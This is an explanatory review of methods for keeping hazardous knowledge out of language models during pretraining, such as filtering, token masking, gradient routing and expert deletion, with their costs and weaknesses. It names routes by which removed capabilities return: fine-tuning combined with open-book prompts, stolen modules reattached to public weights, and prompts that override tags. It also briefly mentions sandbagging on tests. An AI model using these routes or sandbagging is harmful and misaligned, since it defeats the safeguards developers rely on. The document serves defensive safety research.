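A model doesn't need to have learned a fact if it can look it up. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 abstracts of papers related to hazardous biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question from each abstract. They wanted questions that an expert could answer without the abstract, and that a non-expert would find hard without it and trivial with it. They tested the models both without the abstracts (closed-book) and with them (open-book).

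When the prompt included the abstracts, both the filtered and unfiltered models performed well. Filtering had kept the facts out of the weights but left the models able to find an answer in a paragraph. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from answering correctly even when the abstract was in the prompt. But none of the models withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with open-book questions.

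Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have the same weakness, though they didn't test it. That seems very likely, because ablation is supposed to leave reading ability intact. Masked models are probably at least as exposed as filtered ones, since they are trained to use flagged text in the context to predict what follows. Token removal might make a model somewhat worse at using such text. A model that has never read the word "digitalis" may have trouble following a paragraph about it, although it could still copy a phrase from the paragraph into its answer. None of the studies discussed here compares masking and removal in this way.

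The open-book test is deliberately easy. Its questions are trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract, so it doesn't show whether the model could plan an experiment or work out why one had failed, even with many papers in its prompt. Those tasks are closer to what developers fear, and they need background knowledge that no single abstract supplies. Filtered and ablated models might do much worse at them than unfiltered ones.

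For the same reason, the open-book result is consistent with a capability being absent from the weights, but it limits how much protection that absence provides. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from a few examples in its prompt, perhaps found with a search tool. In that case, keeping the facts out of the weights would protect mainly against the misuse of hard-to-find information.

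### Absent from which model?

The ablated copy of a routed model can lack a capability that the full model still has. In GRAM, the clearest example, Roland and colleagues gradually raised a module's contribution from zero to full strength. The capability returned to about the level of the unfiltered baseline, while performance on general text stayed the same. Until someone deletes the module, the capability is stored apart, and anyone who obtains the full weights can switch it on.

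SGTM is a less straightforward case, because the version that forgets best learned biology poorly even before ablation removed most of its knowledge of the subject. Before ablation, the model from the main Wikipedia experiment was as good at biology as an unfiltered model trained with 15% of the compute. After ablation, it was only as good as one trained with about 1%. Loss falls roughly as a power of compute, so a logarithmic scale suits these figures, and on that scale about two fifths of the gap to the unfiltered model existed before ablation. The model probably learned poorly because labelled biology could update only the reserved parameters, which make up less than 2% of the network.

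A filtered model is the right comparison for the ablated copy, and fairly strong evidence suggests that the capability is about equally absent from both, at least for the small models and subjects that researchers have tried. SGTM relearned biology about as slowly as the filtered models, even after allowing for its weaker general ability. GRAM matched filtering before fine-tuning and resisted a small amount of fine-tuning about as well. RMU and MaxEnt failed the same kinds of test, so the tests can detect hidden knowledge when there is a lot of it. The early drop in SGTM's loss suggests that the tests also detect a smaller amount in the ablated model.

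Loss masking has no deletion step, so whatever a masked model learned from flagged text stays in the copy that people use. Rathi and Radford's masked model relearned medicine faster than the one trained with removal, but some of the difference may come from familiarity with the vocabulary rather than medical knowledge. The word "digitalis" had appeared many times in the masked model's training text, and training had adjusted the word's embedding to help predict later words. The other model had to learn a useful embedding for the word first.

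Together with the exams, written answers and probes, this suggests that masking kept most medical facts out of the model but left it better prepared to learn them. That matters much more if the developer plans to publish the weights than if people can only send prompts, because an attacker with the weights would need less text to teach the model the missing facts.

Scale makes it harder to say whether a capability is absent. Roland and colleagues note that larger ablated models fall further behind the unfiltered baseline than smaller ones do, but are still better at the forgotten subjects in absolute terms. Rathi and Radford's scaling results show how both can be true. As compute increases, loss on medical text falls for filtered models, but more slowly than for unfiltered ones.

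Suppose, for illustration, that a filtered and an unfiltered model start with the same medical loss, which then falls as compute to the power −0.02 for the filtered model and −0.05 for the unfiltered one. If the developer increases compute 900-fold, roughly the difference between Rathi and Radford's smallest and largest models, the filtered loss falls by 13% and the unfiltered loss by 29%. The filtered model is now much better at medical text than it was, but its compute slowdown has grown from 1× to about 60×, meaning that an unfiltered model could reach the same loss with about one-sixtieth of the compute.

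If some level of virology skill is dangerous, a large enough filtered model might reach it even if filtering slows its learning enormously. A loss curve doesn't show where that level is, so a claim that a capability is absent has to specify the task as well as the comparison.

### What a model can work out again

Some of the improvement in larger models probably comes from retained subjects. Roland and colleagues accept that when an unwanted capability overlaps substantially with a wanted one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly. Reasoning widens the overlap because a model can combine facts that are not combined in any document.

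Suppose a model has never read that digitalis helps a failing heart, but has learned from ordinary biology how cells move sodium and calcium across their membranes. If it also learns from a chemistry text that a compound in foxglove blocks the pump that moves sodium out, it might work out that calcium would build up in muscle cells and that the heart would contract more forcefully. Masking the medical sentence or routing it to reserved neurons would not prevent this, because every fact the model used came from text that the developer chose to keep.

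The same model would have a much harder time working out a safe dose, because doctors established that by treating patients and seeing what happened, and it can't be derived from the general properties of cells. The methods should therefore offer the most protection where a capability depends on facts found by trial and error, such as the settings that make a difficult laboratory procedure work, and the least where general principles are enough.

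Comparing an ablated model with a filtered one can't show whether a model could deduce the removed knowledge from the biology it retains. Both models have that biology, so both can make the same deduction, and the ablated model will still appear to match the ideal. The relearning tests can't show this either. A better test would give a filtered model problems whose answers follow from the retained subjects, and plenty of room to reason. The models in these experiments are too small to benefit much from that, so their failures are weak evidence of what a far more capable model could derive from the same text.

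Rathi and Radford see a partial remedy in the considerable extra reasoning that a model without ready-made knowledge would need to do about a dangerous task. If the model writes that reasoning out, a separate classifier has much more text in which to spot the problem than if the model could answer straight away.

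## What does each method cost, and what can be done with the finished model?

The methods for removing a capability differ in which labels they need and how much they slow training. Only some of them also give the developer a version of the model that keeps the capability, for users who should have it.

### What the labels cost

Loss masking and token removal need a label for every token in the corpus. Rathi and Radford's final classifier uses two language models of 224 million parameters each, and they estimate that running such a classifier takes a small fraction of the computation used for pretraining. A rough calculation supports this estimate. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running a finished model takes about two. Labelling the 36 billion tokens for their largest model, which has 1.8 billion parameters, would therefore take about 8%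 as much computation as training it. For a model with 180 billion parameters, the same classifier would add less than 0.1%. By the same arithmetic, training the classifier's two language models took about 12% as much computation as training the 1.8-billion-parameter model, but a developer does that only once.

Good labels to train the classifier may be harder to find. Rathi and Radford got their original labels from models far more capable than the ones they trained on the filtered text, and they point out that such a labeler gets harder to find as models grow. A developer training the most capable model yet has no stronger model to label its data.

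Gradient routing can work with coarser labels. Shilov and colleagues gave each Wikipedia article a single topic, and Roland and colleagues labelled whole datasets by source. The people who write dangerous material could also supply some of the labels. The Alignment Research Center already puts a canary string, a distinctive marker that developers can search for, in content related to its tests for power-seeking AI. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* proposes a standard string for each category of dangerous knowledge, and a card attached to each document to list the dangerous passages, the reason for concern and the labeller's confidence. This might work well for research papers and benchmarks, whose authors want to cooperate, but people who post on hacking forums are unlikely to label their posts.

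Tagging can use labels for sentences or documents. It suffers least from false alarms, because the model still learns from a sentence that the classifier wrongly flags.

### What training costs

A masked token takes almost as much computation as any other. It must go through every layer because later tokens draw on it, and the backward pass runs through it for the same reason. If a classifier flags 20% of the tokens, as in some of Rathi and Radford's comparisons, the developer uses nearly as much computation as training on all the text would take, but trains the model to predict only 80% of it. Token removal has the same problem because the placeholders take up the same positions. Deleting a whole document does free computation for other text.

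Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment indicates how much this matters. The table converts each model's final loss into a compute penalty relative to the full unfiltered run, so a negative figure means the model had a lower loss than the unfiltered one.

| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| General subjects | −10% | −15% | 5% |
| Topics related to biology | 7% | 67% | 38% |

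The filtered models gained on general subjects because of the computation they saved. SGTM lost 5%, or 6% according to the paper's introduction. The paper attributes the 6% to the masking operations, but calculates it only from final losses. The figure therefore measures how much less the model learned and excludes any extra time per step.

The difference between 5% and 6% hardly matters, since the conversion is rough. The weak filter removed only 3.7% of the tokens, so a 10% gain seems too large to come from the extra general text alone.

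For a developer choosing between routing and filtering, comparing the two directly is more useful. On general subjects, the SGTM model matched an unfiltered model trained with 95% as much compute, and the weakly filtered model matched one trained with 110%, so SGTM's effective compute was about 14% lower than the weak filter's. The gap was smaller for GRAM, whose compute ratio on general text was 0.02 below the filtered model's at 5 billion parameters.

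Routing also requires bigger changes to the training code. Masking the loss takes very little code because training already calculates a loss for every token. Routing with SGTM has to keep forget text from changing the retained parameters. Training code normally adds up the gradients from all the text in a batch before passing them to the optimizer, and after that the part from forget text can't be separated from the rest. The simplest solution is to put forget text and other text in separate batches, as in most of the GRAM experiments.

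This is manageable on a small system, but it could be awkward on a large one that splits both the model and each batch across thousands of chips. In the Alignment Forum version of their research summary, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues warn that using GRAM in production could be difficult and add a lot of complexity. They have not tested whether its results hold for models much larger than 5 billion parameters.

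### Mixture-of-experts models

Many modern models use a mixture of experts, which Shilov and colleagues list as another gap between their experiments and current practice. In such a model, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a learned router picks a few of them for each token. GRAM has no learned router, although it looks similar and Roland and colleagues' conference abstract calls it "gradient-routed mixture-of-experts".

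A learned router makes confinement harder, because it may send virology text to any expert. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, deal with this in a method called REX. It starts from a finished mixture-of-experts model, so it moves knowledge that the model already has instead of routing it from the start:

1. Find the experts that the router picks more often for hazardous text than for general text. Add copies of them to the model and weaken the originals.
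2. Continue training. Hazardous text updates only the new experts, and general text updates only the old ones, which have to manage without the new ones. The attention layers and embeddings stay fixed.
3. During this training, penalise the router when it sends too little hazardous text to the new experts or ranks them too highly for general text.
4. Delete the new experts, then apply a light RMU treatment to what remains.

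The last step is necessary because some hazardous knowledge stays in the old experts and in the parts that never changed. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters, deleting the new experts lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions by 48.4 percentage points. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, changed by less than 3 points.

Jin and colleagues also found that, over 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on hazardous biology rose from 32.4% to 42.8% with REX and from 44.1% to 78.3% with RMU alone. The original model scored 83.2%. This is encouraging for using removable parts in large mixture-of-experts models, but it probably provides little evidence about attackers. With REX, the developer fine-tunes the full model with the new experts attached and deletes them before release. An outsider who fine-tunes the released copy has no such experts to absorb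 the hazardous material.

### Teaching a model to refuse

A model without medical knowledge still has to respond when a user asks about medicine. Rathi and Radford's filtered models often answered with confident nonsense, and most developers would prefer a refusal.

To test whether such models can learn to refuse, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to answer consumer health questions with a one-sentence refusal and to respond normally to requests from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged which replies to new requests were refusals. In a second version, they trained the models to output a single special refusal token instead of a sentence.

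| Pretraining | Trained to write a refusal | Trained to output a refusal token |
|---|---|---|
| Token removal | Refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model | Refused medical questions much more often than the unfiltered model |
| Loss masking | Refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model | Refused about as often as the unfiltered model |
| Document filtering | Refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones | Refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model, and few ordinary requests |

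Only removal produced the improvement that Rathi and Radford describe as an advantage of token filtering. Masking made little difference in either version. The document-filtered model's tendency to refuse everything mostly disappeared in the second version, so it seems to depend on how the model has to phrase the refusal.

They explain this the same way they explain the probe results, by saying that the model only has to detect words it hasn't trained on. This fits the difference between removal and masking. A masked model reads "digitalis" as often as an unfiltered model does, so the word shouldn't stand out in a question. Document filtering also leaves many medical words in the remaining text.

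If the explanation is right, these refusals are hard to target precisely. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filtering doesn't allow fine control over several unwanted subjects, since their small token-filtered models could barely tell neurology from infectious disease. A developer probably couldn't train such a model to refuse questions about infections but still try to answer questions about strokes. The model might also refuse harmless questions that contain unfamiliar words, such as the name of an obscure mineral. General instructions like Alpaca's probably contain few such words, so the experiment wouldn't have revealed this problem.

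If someone tricks a model into answering when it should refuse, an unfiltered model gives them the medical knowledge, while a model trained with removal gives them mostly nonsense. Rathi and Radford therefore recommend combining filtering with refusal training and other safeguards.

It is less clear how to do this with a routed model. In July 2026, Roland and colleagues listed instruction-tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, among the open problems for GRAM. One likely difficulty is that the right behaviour depends on which modules are on. The model should decline a question about growing a virus when the virology module is off, but answer it for a vetted laboratory when the module is on. If the developer trains refusal into the shared parameters, the model may keep refusing after the module is turned back on. REX, published in October 2026, is a partial answer because the developer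 can fine-tune the full model and delete the experts afterwards. But REX has only one removable part per model, and Jin and colleagues tested it on a different architecture.

### One training run, several models

Routing's main practical attraction is that a single training run can produce both a full model and a restricted one. For example, medical researchers could use the full model while the public uses the restricted one. With filtering, a developer who wants both versions has to train twice or add the missing subject later.

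The default form of SGTM forgets biology best, but it also learns it poorly in the first place. Shilov and colleagues tried relaxing the masks. In one variant, they reserved 256 neurons per layer instead of 64 and let biology text update the embeddings and the outgoing weights of the MLPs.

| SGTM version | Compute penalty on biology before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 85% | 99% |
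| Relaxed masks | 30% | 88% |

For comparison, the weakly filtered model's penalty on biology was 95%. The relaxed version gives trusted users a model that is much better at biology, but the public version keeps somewhat more biology capability than it would with filtering. Before ablation, the relaxed version also matched the unfiltered model on general subjects, so the 5% penalty isn't inevitable.

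GRAM extends the idea to several subjects. A developer can switch each of its four modules on or off independently, so one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 possible models. Filtering would need a separate run for each. The number of models doubles with every added category. Nardo's post lists 16 categories of knowledge that a developer might want to control, from cyberattacks to details of the model's own training, and covering every combination by filtering would take 2¹⁶ = 65,536 runs.

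No developer needs that many models, so the saving depends on how many anyone will use. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with five filtered models, one for each restricted domain and one without any of them, and GRAM took a fifth of the training computation. If a developer needed only a public model and a full one, GRAM would take half the computation of training the two separately. LoRA adapters on a filtered base model offer the same saving. Both methods also reduce the resources needed to serve rarely used versions, because the versions share most of their parameters. Each GRAM module in the 800-million-parameter model had about 49 million parameters, whereas a separate model for virologists would need its own full set of parameters.

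GRAM did better than LoRA when a user needed several subjects at once. With all four modules on, GRAM was as good at virology as with the virology module alone. With all four LoRA adapters on, performance fell in every category. This is probably because each adapter was trained to adjust an otherwise unchanged base model, so adapters can interfere with each other when used together. GRAM's modules had never run together during training either, but its shared parameters had been trained with different modules.

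This advantage matters for a biosecurity team that needs both virology and cybersecurity. So far, though, the evidence for it comes from one experiment, and Roland and colleagues say they can't be sure it holds in general. They published results for six of the sixteen combinations of modules: none, each one alone, and all four.

Developers could also use modules to study the model. Nardo suggests switching dangerous knowledge off in stages and watching how the output changes. For example, if a module held the model's knowledge of its own tests, a developer could check whether the model scores higher without it. A higher score might mean that the full model was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on the test. This is still a proposal, and it would be hard to carry out because a model also learns a lot about testing from general text about AI.

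### Where the switch is

With a routed model, the developer's server controls which parameters run. If GRAM's virology module is off, a user can't switch it on with a prompt. Someone could still reach the module through, for example, a stolen account with virology access or a copy of the full weights.

A tagged model uses the same parameters for every user, and a prompt can sometimes override the tag, as happened with Korbak and colleagues' model.

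The difference is greater if the developer wants to publish the weights. The developer can't safely publish a tagged model, because anyone who downloads it controls the tag. With a routed model, the developer can keep the modules private and publish the ablated copy, which should be about as safe as a filtered model.

However, publishing the shared parameters makes the modules more tempting to steal. In the 800-million-parameter GRAM model, one module would take up about 100 megabytes at two bytes per parameter. A thief who stole that file could attach it to the public copy and immediately restore the virology capability. The same is true of a LoRA adapter, but a developer who filtered virology out completely has no such file.

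Models trained with masking, removal or filtering have no switch for turning the capability on or off. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could offer the filtered model to the public and train the missing text back in to make a fully capable model for trusted users. They expect this to be reasonably efficient for a developer but still quite expensive for an attacker. Both would be doing much the same training, so the difference has to come from the developer's better data and larger computing budget. These give the developer a real advantage over an amateur, but less of one over a state laboratory.

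Roland and colleagues describe GRAM as preliminary research and say that Anthropic had not applied it to its production models as of July 2026. By contrast, Rathi and Radford report that most leading developers already use basic data filtering for safety.

The table compares the methods from the point of view of a developer choosing between them.

| Method | Labels needed | Cost | What the model still understands | How the capability can return |
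|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | One per document | Cheap to run, but loses harmless text in deleted documents | What the remaining text teaches, plus anything in the prompt | Further training on the subject |
| Token removal | One per token | A classifier pass over the corpus, computation spent on placeholders, and gaps in the text | It recognises the subject but knows very little about it | Further training, with the most text of the filtering methods tested |
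| Loss masking | One per token | A classifier pass, and computation spent on tokens the model doesn't learn to predict | It recognises the subject and knows some loose associations | Further training, with about a quarter as much text as after removal |
| Gradient routing | One per document or dataset, and doubtful text can stay unlabelled | About 4–5% slower general learning in the main tests, and more complicated training code | With the reserved part, much or most of the subject; without it, about as much as a filtered model | The developer switches the reserved part on; anyone with only the ablated copy has to train it |
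| Tagging | One per sentence or document | Very little beyond the labels | Everything in the flagged text | Someone changes the tag or finds a prompt that overrides it |
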